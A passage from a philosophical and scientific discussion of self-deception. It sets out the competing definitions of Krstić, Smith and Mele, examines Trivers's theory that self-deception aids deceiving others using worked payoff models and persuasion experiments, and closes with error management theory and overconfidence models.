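His earlier article has the same conditions except the one about not being oneself. Neither version requires the belief to go against the evidence, or even to be false, whereas Mele's list requires a false belief. In Krstić's sense, a person can be misled about whether p by holding a true belief with too much confidence, or by wrongly thinking that he reached it without bias.

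On Krstić's account, the function need not be to mislead oneself. Some crayfish have large claws with little muscle but escalate fights as if they were strong, and biologists have suggested that they deceive themselves. The claws have the function of misleading, so on this account a crayfish is self-deceived if they mislead it as well as its rivals, but not if it is only bluffing. Smith's definition is stricter, at least if read literally. It requires C* to have the purpose of making C misrepresent something, so a trait that evolved only to fool rivals would not make its owner self-deceived, even if it also fooled its owner.

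### Testing whether people are being themselves

If self-deception requires a behaviour whose function is to mislead, we need a way to tell which behaviours have that function. Krstić thinks it fairly uncontroversial that rationalisations are designed to mislead, so he finds Sid's case easy. But he also considers a man who believes that his wife loves him although all the evidence is that she married him for money. The man seems to ignore unpleasant truths, but people also look away from unpleasant sights, and they may do so as an involuntary response to stress, not in order to be misled. Krstić admits that it is sometimes unclear whether his condition about function holds, but he replies that defining a phenomenon and finding a way to identify it are separate tasks.

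Mele and others recommend identifying self-deception by asking what the person's impartial cognitive peers would believe, meaning people of similar education and intelligence who have the same evidence and no stake in the answer. If most of them would reject the belief, the person is probably self-deceived. Krstić objects that this test misclassifies people who are ahead of their time. Ignaz Semmelweis found that doctors could greatly reduce deaths from childbed fever by disinfecting their hands, but this conflicted with the medical theories of the day and his colleagues ridiculed him. The test would therefore count him as self-deceived. The example is not decisive, because some of those colleagues took offence at being told to wash their hands and so were hardly impartial.

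Krstić would compare a person's reasoning with that person's normal reasoning. If a desire or emotion causes a difference, we should suspect self-deception, whatever other people would conclude. The phrase "not being yourself" comes from job interviews, where advisers tell candidates for academic posts to act like the ideal candidate instead of being themselves.

The two tests give different results in one invented case. Unlike most people, Ben habitually jumps to conclusions about why others behave as they do. His partner is having an affair, and he would realise it if he jumped to a conclusion as usual. But because he badly wants her to be faithful, he weighs the evidence carefully for once and decides that she is. His friends, who always weigh evidence carefully, agree with him. Ben would not count as self-deceived under the peer test, but Krstić says he is, because his wish made him abandon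 his usual way of reasoning.

Hanna also tends to reason badly, which would have led her to suspect an innocent partner. Her wish that he be faithful makes her reason well, and she reaches the true and justified belief that he is. Krstić counts her as self-deceived too, because she is wrong about how she would normally have reasoned and about why she didn't reason that way this time.

This is hard to accept, because Hanna is right about her partner, for good reasons, and is mistaken only about herself. It is also hard to see how careful reasoning could have the function of misleading her. Ben is a more plausible self-deceiver, though perhaps only because his belief happens to be false.

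Johnny Bravo, a cartoon character, takes every woman's rejection for flirting because he is certain that he is irresistible. Krstić says that Johnny is not self-deceived, since he reasons consistently from a false premise. Sid might be like him, because Mele does not say how Sid interprets refusals from other women, or refusals that other men receive. Krstić supposes that Sid makes an exception for Roz and would easily see that she did not want to date another man. If so, his wish has made him depart from his normal reasoning, and he meets the test for self-deception. He would meet it even if Roz really were playing hard to get, because he would still be wrong about why he believed it.

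We can apply the test without knowing whether the belief is true, which is a practical advantage. Krstić describes Maria, whose husband Arnold has lost interest in sex, has put a password on his phone and exchanges what look like love signals with an actress. Maria has an innocent explanation for each. Her friends think he is obviously having an affair, but they may be jumping to conclusions. If Maria would have concluded from the same evidence that a friend's husband was having an affair, we can say that she is deceiving herself.

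However, the test shows only that a motive changed how a person reasons. Krstić infers from this that the change has a function. He argues that Sid can satisfy his wish only if he is misled, so Sid departs from his normal reasoning for a reason and not by chance, and the function of the departure must be to mislead him. The firefly's flash, by contrast, has a function because females that gave it ate better and left more offspring. Krstić himself takes a thing's function to be whatever natural selection or a comparable process has recently favoured it for, but nothing in the story of Sid and Roz involves such a process. A change in reasoning that satisfies a wish is evidence of motivation, which deflationists have never denied.

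### Whether the victim needs a component that tracks the truth

Krstić first disagrees with Smith about character C, the component whose purpose is to represent something accurately. Krstić says that a deceiver does not need it. In Shakespeare's play, Iago deceives Othello by exploiting his jealousy, which does not have the purpose of representing the world accurately. The book adds that a skilful manipulator could also exploit mental mechanisms that reduce anxiety or restore consistency among a person's attitudes.

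The example does not seem to refute Smith. Iago exploits Othello's jealousy, but the error is in Othello's judgement about whether his wife is faithful. Othello forms that judgement from what he sees and hears, using capacities that do have the function of getting such things right, and Smith can take these capacities as C. The same reply covers manipulators who exploit anxiety, provided the victim ends up with a false belief.

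Smith's requirement may still be too strong for simple animals, if it is doubtful whether they represent anything. The psychologist Robert Kurzban has a weaker requirement in *Defining Deception*. He says deception occurs when a trait breaks a relationship between a stimulus and the world that another organism's traits evolved to exploit. For example, an anglerfish's lure is a small, wriggling piece of tissue, and its prey evolved to approach small wriggling things because these are usually food. Like Artiga and Paternotte, Kurzban leaves costs and benefits out of his definition. He doesn't mention representation either, but the victim must still rely on something that normally holds. Krstić's definition probably requires this too, since a creature that relied on nothing could not be misled.

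The two also differ over how much a single deception can cover. Smith connects C* to one feature of the world, while Krstić allows a behaviour to mislead about a whole subject. For example, a mother who deceives herself about her son's cannabis may begin to deceive herself about why she has stopped cleaning his room, where she might find the drug. Krstić could treat this as one self-deception and Smith as two, so the difference is probably one of convenience.

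### Beliefs that the self-deceived person does not want

Krstić also objects that Smith requires self-deception to bring a benefit that explains why the person deceives herself. Many self-deceivers come to believe something they would much rather not. Philosophers have called this twisted, dreadful or negative self-deception, and Krstić calls it unwelcome.

His main example is Zelda, whom he based on the documented jealousy of Zelda Fitzgerald and an anonymous confession he found online. Zelda is sure that her husband Scott is having an affair with his new friend Ernest. She remembers Scott going to the bathroom one night in Paris and becomes convinced that he was really visiting Ernest. She even takes the fact that he seems so unlikely to cheat as evidence against him. The belief makes her miserable, and she wants it to be false. She also has no wish to convince other people of it, since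 she is probably ashamed of the affair. Her case therefore doesn't fit well with the biologist Robert Trivers's hypothesis that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others.

Philosophers have looked for a hidden benefit in such cases. Annette Barnes suggests that an unwelcome belief can spare a person a worse one. In her example, John's friend George refuses to do him a favour but does it when John's wife asks. John concludes that the two are having an affair, and so avoids the thought that George likes her better than him. This explanation works only if John cares more about George's regard than about his wife's fidelity, which is unlikely. Dana Nelkin and Eric Funkhouser propose that people like Zelda want to hold the unwelcome belief because it keeps them on their guard. Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett reply that people can take precautions without holding the belief.

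Mele's explanation is stronger. A jealous person may find it worse to trust an unfaithful husband than to suspect a faithful one, and so may need very little evidence to believe he is having an affair. Krstić objects that nothing had threatened Zelda's marriage until she became suspicious, so the theory does not explain where the threat came from. He concedes that earlier partners might have hurt her, in which case she would already have been jealous. Mele's theory then explains her case well, though the benefit comes from avoiding serious errors in general, not from this particular belief.

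Krstić then identifies a benefit to Zelda. Her marriage is in difficulty, and believing that Scott is having an affair lets her blame him for it and protects her good opinion of herself. Krstić gives a similar explanation for an athlete who always persuades herself that she is injured before big competitions, because the injury gives her an excuse if she fails. So on his own account, Zelda's case does not refute the idea that self-deception benefits the self-deceiver.

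Krstić also discusses a harder case, in which the parents of a child who has died of leukaemia convince themselves that they are to blame. No evidence suggests this, and the belief adds guilt to their grief. He proposes that they are punishing themselves, perhaps to grieve in the way they think the child deserves. If he is right, they deceive themselves to bring about a result that does them no good.

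The parents are a counterexample to Smith's definition if it requires every act of self-deception to benefit the person, but not if misleading need only have helped the mechanism to spread in the past. Krstić allows that a self-deceptive behaviour may have been useful in the past, may be triggered where it cannot help, or may have evolved because it misled other people, and Smith could accept all of this without changing his definition. Krstić rejects the suggestion that such beliefs come from a protective mechanism that has misfired, because the suggestion assumes that self-deception is protective. That is a fair complaint against someone who offers no independent evidence for the mechanism, but it does not show that the suggestion is false.

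Krstić also points out that harmful traits can persist. Some goats go rigid for ten or twenty seconds when startled, which is no help against a predator, but farmers keep them because the goats cannot jump fences. This explains how a trait can survive without helping an animal in danger, but not how a trait that never did anyone any good by misleading could come to have misleading as its function. Krstić attributes a desire to suffer to the grieving parents, which satisfies his condition about motives. He does not identify any past process that favoured self-blame because it misled people, so his condition about function remains unsupported.

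## Self-deception as an aid to persuading others: models and experiments

Nobody has identified anything that selection could have favoured in the grieving parents' self-blame, and the biologist Robert Trivers saw a similar difficulty with self-deception in general. In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000), he argues that an animal living alone would seem to gain nothing by misrepresenting the world to itself, but that animals living with others can gain by deceiving them. Trivers proposed that they do this better when they also deceive themselves, an idea he first suggested in 1976 in the foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If he is right, self-deception has the kind of history that would give it the function of misleading.

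### Why a sincere mistake can beat a lie

Suppose a man selling a car knows that the gearbox is failing. His worry about being caught may show in his eyes, his voice or his sweating palms, and if he tries to hide it, he may sound rehearsed. He also has to hold back the truth while making up something plausible. Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* quotes Trivers's names for these three signs of lying: nervousness, control and cognitive load. A seller who has persuaded himself that the gearbox is sound has nothing to hide.

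Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add that self-deceivers may face less retribution if their deception is discovered. They also argue that people who overrate themselves show more confidence than is warranted, which brings social advantages even when they are not telling a particular lie.

In Trivers's original model, a person stores true and false information at the same time. The false information tends to be in the conscious mind, which other people see first, and the true information in the unconscious. Trivers thought the brain had time to arrange this, because a signal from the finger reaches it in about 20 milliseconds but takes about 500 to register in consciousness. (That leaves time for editing, but does not show that the editing is deceptive.)

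His favourite example was his own habit of pocketing other people's pens, lighters and chalk without noticing, which he had done for at least forty years. He thought being unaware of it helped him because he could be sincerely surprised if anyone accused him, and the stealing did not interrupt what he was saying. He sometimes pocketed the chalk he was lecturing with, which is a failure to perform the habit's function, if it has one.

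Trivers cites Gur and Sackeim's voice experiments in support of his model. However, the skin response in those experiments depends on sweating, and Trivers expects sweaty palms to be one of the signs that give liars away. If unconscious knowledge can make people sweat, keeping knowledge out of consciousness does not fully hide it. Trivers could reply that liars sweat because they fear being caught, and that people who do not know they are lying have no such fear. He suggested testing whether self-deceivers are harder for people and lie detectors to catch.

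In *Deceiving ourselves about self-deception*, a commentary published with von Hippel and Trivers's article, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (2011) objects that the theory does not explain why consciousness is involved. He asks why unconscious robots would bother to misinform themselves in order to misinform others better, and he thinks that if we were merely machines for surviving and reproducing, there would be no problem of self-deception to solve. This seems hasty, because a robot that hesitated whenever its words conflicted with its records would lie better if something altered the records, even if it were not conscious. Harnad's objection is stronger against Trivers's definition of self-deception as misrepresentation to the conscious mind, since Trivers does not explain what consciousness contributes. Smith's definition avoids the problem because it requires only a component whose function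 is to represent something accurately.

### Lying about food by the river

The harm of being wrong is a more serious problem for Trivers. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen, who thinks that self-deception is a by-product of other features of the mind, illustrates it with an early human who knows that there is food by the river and is asked whether there is any. If he lies successfully, he gets all of it. If he tells the truth, he gets half. If he convinces himself that there is none, he doesn't go to the river and gets nothing. *The Spandrels of Self-Deception* concludes that self-deception could have been advantageous only if it occurred almost exclusively when lying was useful. Van Leeuwen adds that this sounds very unlike the self-deception we encounter.

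We can work the example out with invented numbers. Let the food be worth 10 units. An honest man shares it and gets 5. A man who lies knowingly is believed six times in ten, and then gets 10. Otherwise the two go to the river together, and he gets his half but loses 4 units because nobody trusts him any more. On average he gets

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (5 − 4) = 6.4

A man who believes his own lie is more convincing, so suppose that people believe him nine times in ten. When they believe him, he stays at home and gets nothing. When they don't, he goes along with them and gets his half, which is worth 5, and he is not penalized because his mistake was honest. He therefore averages only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

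He can do better if his false belief wears off after the other person has left but before the food is gone. If this happens with probability r, he gets 9r + 0.5 on average, which is more than 6.4 only if r is greater than about 0.66.

The same comparison can be made for other lies. Let p be the probability that people believe a knowing liar and q the probability that they believe a sincere one. Let G be the extra gain from being believed, L the penalty for being caught in a lie, and K the average cost of acting on the false belief. Believing the lie then pays better than telling it knowingly when

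(q − p) × G + (1 − p) × L > K

By the river, the left side is 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.1. K is 9 for a man who never comes to his senses.

False beliefs about oneself may do much less harm. Suppose a man overrates his skill as a hunter and the gain from convincing others is again 3.1. If he tries something beyond him on one hunt in a hundred and loses 100 units each time, K is only 1 and the belief benefits him overall. If he loses 500 units each time, K is 5 and the belief harms him overall. Trivers's theory is therefore more plausible for inflated views of oneself than for lies about where the food is. Inflated views are common. Trivers cites a survey in which 94 per cent of professors put themselves in the top half of their profession.

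Trivers's example of the rare but enormous harm self-deception can do is the crash of Air Florida Flight 90, which he analysed with a colleague. During take-off the co-pilot repeatedly pointed out instrument readings that did not make sense. While they could still have stopped safely, the pilot spoke only once, to explain a reading away. Trivers suggests that the pilot's overconfidence had probably served him well in many minor situations.

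Funkhouser (2017), in *Is self-deception an effective non-cooperative strategy?*, argues that Trivers's account covers only some cases and that a better one would count the effects of false beliefs on the self as well as on others. He gives formulas for the best attitude a person could take towards a proposition, given both kinds of effect. He pays particular attention to conflicted self-deception as an alternative to complete delusion.

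The river example shows why partial self-deception might be useful. Suppose a man is only half convinced that there is no food. He persuades people eight times in ten, and when he does, he still goes to the river four times in five because of his doubt. If nobody punishes him when he fails, he gets 0.8 × 10 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4 on average, which is more than either the knowing liar or the wholly deceived man gets. Real conflict may not work this way. Doubt might also make a person less convincing, which would reduce the advantage.

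### When listeners learn to discount confidence

So far we have assumed that listeners are equally easy to fool however common self-deception is. In reality, how common it is should affect how easily they are fooled. Evolutionary game theory deals with such cases, where a trait's success depends on what others in the population do.

Consider a population in which half the people are able and half are not. The able ones are confident, and so is a share s of the others, because they deceive themselves. Listeners cannot observe ability and have to decide whether to take a confident person as a partner. An able partner brings a listener 3 units and an unable one costs 5. Among confident people, 1/(1 + s) are able and s/(1 + s) are not, so accepting them brings the listener on average

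(3 − 5s)/(1 + s)

This is positive when s is below 0.6. Listeners then benefit from trusting confidence, and self-deception spreads if the benefits of the partnerships it wins outweigh its disadvantages. Once more than 60 per cent of the unable people are overconfident, listeners do better to ignore confidence. The bias then has only disadvantages for those who have it, and it becomes rarer again.

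The two sides balance when s is exactly 0.6 and listeners trust confident people just often enough that the bias's average gain equals its loss. If the bias gains a person 5 units when a listener trusts him and loses him 1 unit whether or not he is trusted, the gain and loss are equal when listeners trust one confident person in five. Real populations might circle around these values without settling on them.

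In the model, self-deception can persist even though listeners adapt to it, much as male scorpion flies that imitate females persist as a minority. At equilibrium, self-deceivers do no better on average than people of low ability who see themselves accurately. Misleading others could therefore still be the effect that spread the bias, even if researchers found that overconfident people are no better off today. Self-deception does harm listeners, however. In an interview with Cook, in *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, Trivers said that its benefit comes from deceiving others better and that its effect on the group as a whole may be negative.

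### Gathering one-sided evidence before persuading

For forty years Trivers's idea had no direct experimental support. Megan Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) tested it step by step in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, they asked 306 people online to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man named Mark and offered a bonus that depended on how effective it was. Some had to present Mark as likable, some had to present him as unlikable, and others could convey whatever impression they formed.

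Participants learned about Mark from short videos and could stop watching at any break. Some saw him recycling or returning a wallet in the early videos and catcalling or punching a friend in the later ones. Others saw the videos in the opposite order. People who had to make Mark likable stopped sooner if the good deeds came first. They also came to like him more, and other participants found their essays more convincing. People who had to make him unlikable showed the corresponding pattern.

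The comparison of the two orders shows that the task affected when people stopped looking. It is less clear that their beliefs made them persuasive, because the researchers did not assign the beliefs, and someone who likes Mark easily may also write better about his good side. It is also unclear whether the participants deceived themselves. A writer who must praise Mark and has seen enough good deeds to fill a speech has a sensible reason to stop, and liking Mark is a fair response to what she has seen. She makes a mistake only if she forgets that she stopped early because she had enough for the speech.

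In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) paid some participants to judge accurately how well they had done on a test and others to convince a group that they had done well. Participants who expected to persuade others overestimated their performance more often. When they could gather information about it, they did so in a way that brought more positive feedback. Soldà and colleagues also found that the resulting increase in confidence made people more persuasive.

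### Confidence in an interview

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele designed an experiment to measure how much a person's confidence contributes to persuasion. They published the results in 2019, and their 2017 working paper, *Deception and Self-Deception*, describes the design in detail.

In Munich, 288 participants solved up to 15 visual puzzles in ten minutes, in groups of four. The researchers then told half of them that they would soon be interviewed by "employers" and could earn 15 euros by convincing an employer that they had finished in the top two of their group. The other half, who would later play the employers, did not yet know about the interviews. Before the interviews, everyone privately stated the probability that they were in the top two. The payment for this answer gave them an incentive to be honest.

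Two in every four people are in the top two, so the answers should have averaged 50 per cent. People who did not know about the interviews averaged 57.8 per cent, and those who did averaged 62.0. The difference of 4.2 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and one at least that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty (p = 0.049). On this evidence, the prospect of persuading someone raised confidence a little, but people were already overconfident without it, and that accounted for most of the overconfidence.

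The next step was meant to separate the effect of confidence from the effects of looks, charm or ability. Each participant saw a ball drawn from an urn of 20, of which 15 were black if the participant was in the top two and 5 were black otherwise. Two people with equally good results could therefore see different balls by luck, and the one who saw a black ball became more confident. In the interviews, each contestant said only one sentence, giving the probability that he or she was in the top two. Nobody could mention the ball, so it could affect the employers only through the contestant's confidence.

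In the standard version of the interviews, each extra percentage point of confidence raised the employers' estimate of the contestant's chances by about 0.32 points. Part of this effect came from what contestants said, since more confident contestants claimed higher chances. But among contestants who claimed the same chances, those who were privately more confident still got higher estimates. Knowing about the interview had raised confidence by 4.2 points, which would have raised the employers' estimates by only about 1.3 points.

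Sober distinguishes selection of a trait from selection for it. If only a confident manner matters to listeners, then selection may have been for the manner, with the belief behind it a side effect. Testing this would require comparing people who behave the same way but hold different beliefs. Schwardmann and van der Weele came close by comparing people who made the same claim. Their result suggests that conviction itself, or something hard to fake that comes with it, helped persuade listeners.

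In a third of the sessions, employers took a three-minute lesson in spotting lies before the interviews. These employers seemed to respond to the contestants' ability rather than their confidence. If this held generally, self-deception would do little to help persuade a trained listener. But only 7 of the 48 contestants in those sessions had received misleading news from the urn, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion. That is too few to separate the effect of confidence from that of ability.

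A second experiment with 400 people confirmed that expecting an interview raises confidence. Those who knew about it reported 60.8 per cent confidence, and those who did not reported 54.4 (p = 0.006). This time some of the contestants learned about the interviews only after stating their beliefs. Contestants who had known all along did no better, probably because the others had become almost as confident by the end of the interviews. So the experiments show separately that the prospect of persuading raises confidence and that confidence persuades, but they do not directly show that people who deceived themselves beforehand won more interviews.

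Schwardmann and van der Weele also asked why confidence rose. They found weak evidence that the rise was larger among people who believed that confidence helps in an interview. They found no sign that people became more confident to avoid feeling guilty about lying, to look consistent, or to enjoy the thought of winning, but the estimates were fairly imprecise and do not rule out these motives. Assertive people were more confident to begin with and responded less to learning about the interview.

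The researchers call self-deception a useful metaphor for a change in confidence caused by the consequences of holding a belief. They suggest that people may simply fail to take in bad news about themselves, and do not think their participants held two contradictory beliefs. Someone who never took in the bad news has no hidden knowledge of the truth that sweating could reveal, but also has no accurate belief to fall back on when the false one becomes harmful.

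### Debaters who come to believe their side

Laboratory interviews are short and the stakes are small. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) looked for the same effect at four international debating competitions between 2019 and 2021, with more than 400 participants from 58 countries. Each team learned the topic, was randomly assigned a side, had 15 minutes to prepare without doing any research, and then debated for an hour.

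Debaters were assigned sides at random, so those on opposite sides should have held similar views on average. But just before the debate, their beliefs about the relevant facts had shifted towards the side they had to defend, and they were overconfident in the strength of their position. The shift was smaller than in laboratory studies. It persisted through the hour of argument and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger, so the debaters were probably not just saying what suited their team. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), an early summary of the results, also reports more support for charities that matched the assigned side, but the 2022 abstract mentions only beliefs and confidence.

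The debaters had persuaded themselves, but self-persuasion is not necessarily self-deception. *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (Zhang and Rand, 2025) makes the same point about this kind of research. Someone who spends 15 minutes looking for arguments on one side will find some, including good ones she had never thought of, and she may be right to change her mind a little. She would be biased if she failed to allow for not having looked for arguments on the other side. Even then, the bias might not be motivated, because people tend to underrate what they have not considered, whether or not they have a stake in the answer.

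The interview experiment is better evidence here. Contestants who learned about the interviews got no new information about their results and had no arguments to prepare, yet they rated themselves higher than those who had not heard about them. This suggests that a motive biased their ratings. A deflationist can accept this, since wanting to win a prize may bias people's judgement without any mechanism selected for misleading them.

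### From present benefit to past selection

These experiments support the claims that believing something makes a person more persuasive and that people shift their beliefs when they have someone to persuade. Trivers's account also requires that people in the past who deceived themselves left more descendants because of it, and enough more to make up for the disadvantages of self-deception. Experiments on volunteers in Munich cannot show whether this happened.

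The flexibility of the effect is some evidence that it has a function. A mere by-product of, say, limited memory should not grow when someone offers 15 euros for a convincing performance. However, the participants may have learned in school and at work that confidence is rewarded. If learning can confer functions, as Garson thinks, misleading oneself might be a function of a habit they acquired within a few years, rather than of a trait inherited from our ancestors. The experiments are consistent with both a learned and an evolved function.

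Van Leeuwen denies that self-deception occurs where Trivers's theory predicts it. If the capacity evolved to help liars, he argues, people should deceive themselves mostly when lying would be useful. He describes a quarterback who calms his nerves by convincing himself that his coach will not be angry if he plays badly. The quarterback has no wish to convince anyone else. Liars also often know that they are lying. In many other cases, only the self-deceiver believes the story. Van Leeuwen cites a study by Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross at the University of Waterloo, in which students predicted the future of their romantic relationships less accurately than their roommates and parents did.

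This shows that self-deception does not usually aid lying now, but the mechanism could still have been selected for doing so. Male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles because they evolved an attraction to the shiny brown backs of females. Similarly, a mechanism that evolved to help people lie by raising their confidence whenever something was at stake might well also comfort quarterbacks. The students' case is harder to explain this way, because our ancestors probably lived among people who knew them as well as roommates do. Such people would have been good at noticing nervousness, which makes sincerity valuable, but also at noticing that a boast was false, which makes the boast useless.

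Von Hippel and his collaborators found mixed evidence on this last point in a two-year study of almost 1,000 high school boys in Australia, as Scientific American reports. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular over time, but did not become better athletes or mentally healthier. Boys who overrated their intelligence gained nothing measurable. The researchers suggest that teenage boys may care more about sport than intelligence. The athletic result favours Trivers, since classmates can see for themselves who is good at sport and were apparently still impressed. But popularity at school is not reproductive success, and whatever leads a boy to overrate himself may also make him good company.

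Van Leeuwen also questions whether the right variation existed for selection to act on. Trivers's supporters use a similar argument against the rival idea that people overrate themselves in order to stay motivated. *Living a Lie* argues that evolution could simply have made people more motivated, without distorting their view of reality. The same argument could apply to lying. If nervousness gave liars away, selection could have made them calmer, and they would have kept the food by the river. Perhaps calm liars never arose, or perhaps calm is hard to fake for people who know they may be beaten up if caught. The argument does not refute Trivers, but it means that his theory needs evidence about which alternatives self-deception competed with.

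Trivers also suggested sources of self-deception other than its role in helping people to deceive others. One of these suggestions changes an assumption about Smith's definition, that a deceiving component and the component it deceives share the same evolutionary fate. Some genes are active only if they come from the mother, and others only if they come from the father. A person's maternal relatives carry copies of the maternal genes but usually not of the paternal ones, so the two sets of genes can benefit from different behaviour. Trivers imagines brain tissue influenced by maternal genes overstating the value of family while other tissue discounts the message. In that case one part of a person could mislead another for its own benefit, as an orchid misleads a wasp. He offered this as a possibility, and his evidence was indirect. In mice, cells with only maternal genes thrive in the cortex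 and those with only paternal genes thrive in the hypothalamus, which does not show that either deceives the other.

If self-deception evolved to help deceive others, it might exist in other animals. Trivers expected that two animals sizing each other up before a fight would pay attention to how strong the opponent seems to think it is, so an animal that overrated itself might win without fighting. The biologists Michael Angilletta, Gregory Kubitz and Robbie Wilson suggested in 2019 that the weak crayfish that escalate fights are an example of self-deception.

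If such a crayfish is not simply bluffing, it might still be following a rule, such as escalating if its claws are big, without estimating its strength. Even if it does overestimate its strength, the error may be an accidental effect of claws that evolved to fool rivals. To show that crayfish were selected for fooling themselves, we would have to compare weak crayfish with equally large claws and find that those that overestimate their strength win more and leave more offspring than those that judge it correctly, despite the harm from fights they should have avoided.

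## Biased beliefs that pay, or persist, without any function to mislead

A crayfish could gain by overrating itself even if it fooled no other crayfish. It would press claims that a more accurate animal would drop, and it would sometimes win because its rival had misjudged the odds too. Other biases might have spread because they were beneficial for reasons unrelated to deceiving anyone, or because they came with some other beneficial trait. These possibilities are alternatives to Trivers's hypothesis that we deceive ourselves in order to deceive others better. They also matter for Smith's definition, under which a mechanism deceives its owner only if selection favoured it for misleading.

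### When one mistake costs more than another

Suppose an animal finds berries that may be poisonous. Let p be the proposition that they are, and P the probability that p is true. If the animal wrongly accepts p, it loses a meal, which costs C1. If it wrongly rejects p, it falls ill, which costs C2. Treating the berries as poisonous is a mistake only when they are not, so it costs (1 − P) × C1 on average. Treating them as safe costs P × C2. The animal therefore does better to avoid them when

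(1 − P) × C1 < P × C2

which rearranges to

P > C1/(C1 + C2)

If a lost meal does 1 unit of harm and an illness does 9, the animal does better to avoid a bush whenever the chance that it is poisonous is above 1/10. Suppose 20 of 100 bushes are poisonous and the animal cannot tell which. If it avoids them all, it makes 80 mistakes, which do 80 units of harm. If it eats from them all, it makes only 20 mistakes, but they do 180 units of harm.

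The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss built error management theory on this reasoning. They propose that where one kind of error regularly reduced our ancestors' reproductive success more than another, selection favoured a bias towards the less harmful error. For example, men seem to overestimate women's sexual interest, which Haselton and Buss explain by arguing that a missed chance to reproduce reduced a man's reproductive success more than a rejection did.

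Mele applies the same idea to individuals. He draws on psychological work on lay hypothesis testing (how ordinary people check their hunches), according to which people try above all to avoid the errors that would be worst for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Josh, whose favourite chocolate may come from exploited farmers. If he wrongly believed this, he would give up a great pleasure for nothing. If, to use invented numbers, that error would be nine times as bad for him as wrongly denying it, he will believe it only if it seems more than 90 per cent likely. If Josh worked for a fair-trade organisation, eating tainted chocolate could ruin his credibility. If that made the two errors equally bad, his threshold would drop to 50 per cent, although he would love the chocolate as much as before.

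This is Mele's answer to Bermúdez's question of why equally strong desires do not always bias people's thinking. Bermúdez replies that someone in Josh's position still might not deceive himself. That is true, but intentionalists cannot explain why people intend to deceive themselves in one case and not in another, so neither side has a complete explanation.

Josh's threshold depends on what he cares about now, whereas Haselton and Buss are concerned with how much errors reduced the number of offspring our ancestors had. Mele therefore explains Josh's bias without appealing to a history of selection or giving the bias a function.

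### Biased action from accurate belief

The threshold determines when to act as if p were true, which is not the same as believing p. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, illustrate this with George Clooney in a singles bar. Suppose a missed opportunity would be so much worse for him than a slap in the face that he should approach any woman who is more than 1 per cent likely to welcome it. If 2 per cent of women would, and he knows this, he will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98 per cent of the time. He will look overconfident, but his beliefs are accurate.

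Behaviour can be lopsided even when one error is only moderately worse than the other. Leaving aside random variation in choices, the probability needed for action is a half when the two errors are equally bad, a third when wrongly failing to act is twice as bad as wrongly acting, and a tenth when it is nine times as bad. Observers who see people making one kind of error far more often than the other therefore cannot conclude that their beliefs are biased. McKay and Efferson complain that Haselton and her colleague Daniel Nettle blur the distinction between belief and behaviour by counting people as having adopted a belief when they merely behave as if it were true. Likewise, if Josh thinks it 60 per cent likely that the farmers are exploited and buys the chocolate anyway, he may be selfish, but he is not deceiving himself.

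McKay and Efferson think selection could have distorted the beliefs as well, but only if something prevented our ancestors from having accurate ones. People tend to underestimate how long an approaching sound will take to reach them, which gives them time to prepare. An accurate estimate combined with a habit of preparing early would be better still. But if the brain cannot spare the resources for the calculations that accuracy requires, an estimate that is too early is better than one that is too late. McKay and Efferson do not claim to know what prevents accuracy. They also note that evolutionary psychologists who divide the mind into many independent modules have less reason to expect such limits, because selection could perfect each module separately.

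Some experiments do suggest biased belief. Antonia Abbey had pairs of strangers, a man and a woman, talk while hidden observers watched. The male observers saw more sexual intent in the women than the female observers did. Since both groups watched the same conversations, at least one seems to have been biased, though McKay and Efferson point out that the groups may have brought different experience to the task. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) combined a model with an experiment on choices. The results support the view that when people currently stand to lose more from one kind of error than another, they make fewer errors of that kind and more of the other. In the model, an inherited bias could distort how beliefs evolved, but unless the bias was strong, beliefs often still moved in the right direction.

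If selection only lowered the threshold for action, it did not favour misleading. False alarms are then a side effect of avoiding something worse, and an animal that avoided every poisonous berry without wasting a good one would do better. But selection could also favour distorting the estimate itself. Suppose a component in the brain takes a fairly accurate estimate of danger and raises it before it reaches the systems that control behaviour. If animals with this component left more offspring because the raised estimate made them careful, the component spread by making an estimate wrong, and it would satisfy Smith's definition. A difference in how much harm the two kinds of error do is therefore compatible with a function to mislead, but biased behaviour alone is not evidence of one.

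### Claiming more than you can defend

In 2011 the political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published a model in which overconfidence itself is advantageous. Two people can each claim a resource worth V. If only one claims it, that person gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger takes the resource. Each misjudges the other's strength to some extent, and claims the resource if their own strength plus an amount k exceeds their estimate of the rival's. k is zero for an unbiased person and positive for an overconfident one.

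Suppose that everyone misjudges rivals by exactly two points, too high half the time and too low the other half, and that everyone is unbiased except Ada, who is very slightly overconfident. Her bias matters only when she would otherwise just have held back. This happens in two situations, which are equally common:

- Ada is about two points weaker than her rival but has underestimated him. He sees himself as stronger whichever way he errs, so he claims too, and she loses the fight. Her bias costs her c.
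- Ada is about two points stronger but has overestimated him. Half the time he overestimates her too and stays away, so she gains V. The other half he underestimates her and claims, and she wins the fight and gains V − c. On average she gains V − c/2.

Together these come to V − 3c/2, so a little overconfidence helps when the resource is worth more than one and a half times the cost of fighting. If V is 10 and c is 4, Ada gains 4 over the two situations. If c is 8, she loses 2. When the bias helps, it can spread and grow until it is as large as people's misjudgements of one another, here two points. A larger bias would only lead people into fights they lose. Johnson and Fowler concluded that populations tend to become overconfident when the contested resources are valuable enough, and that unbiased strategies are stable only under limited conditions.

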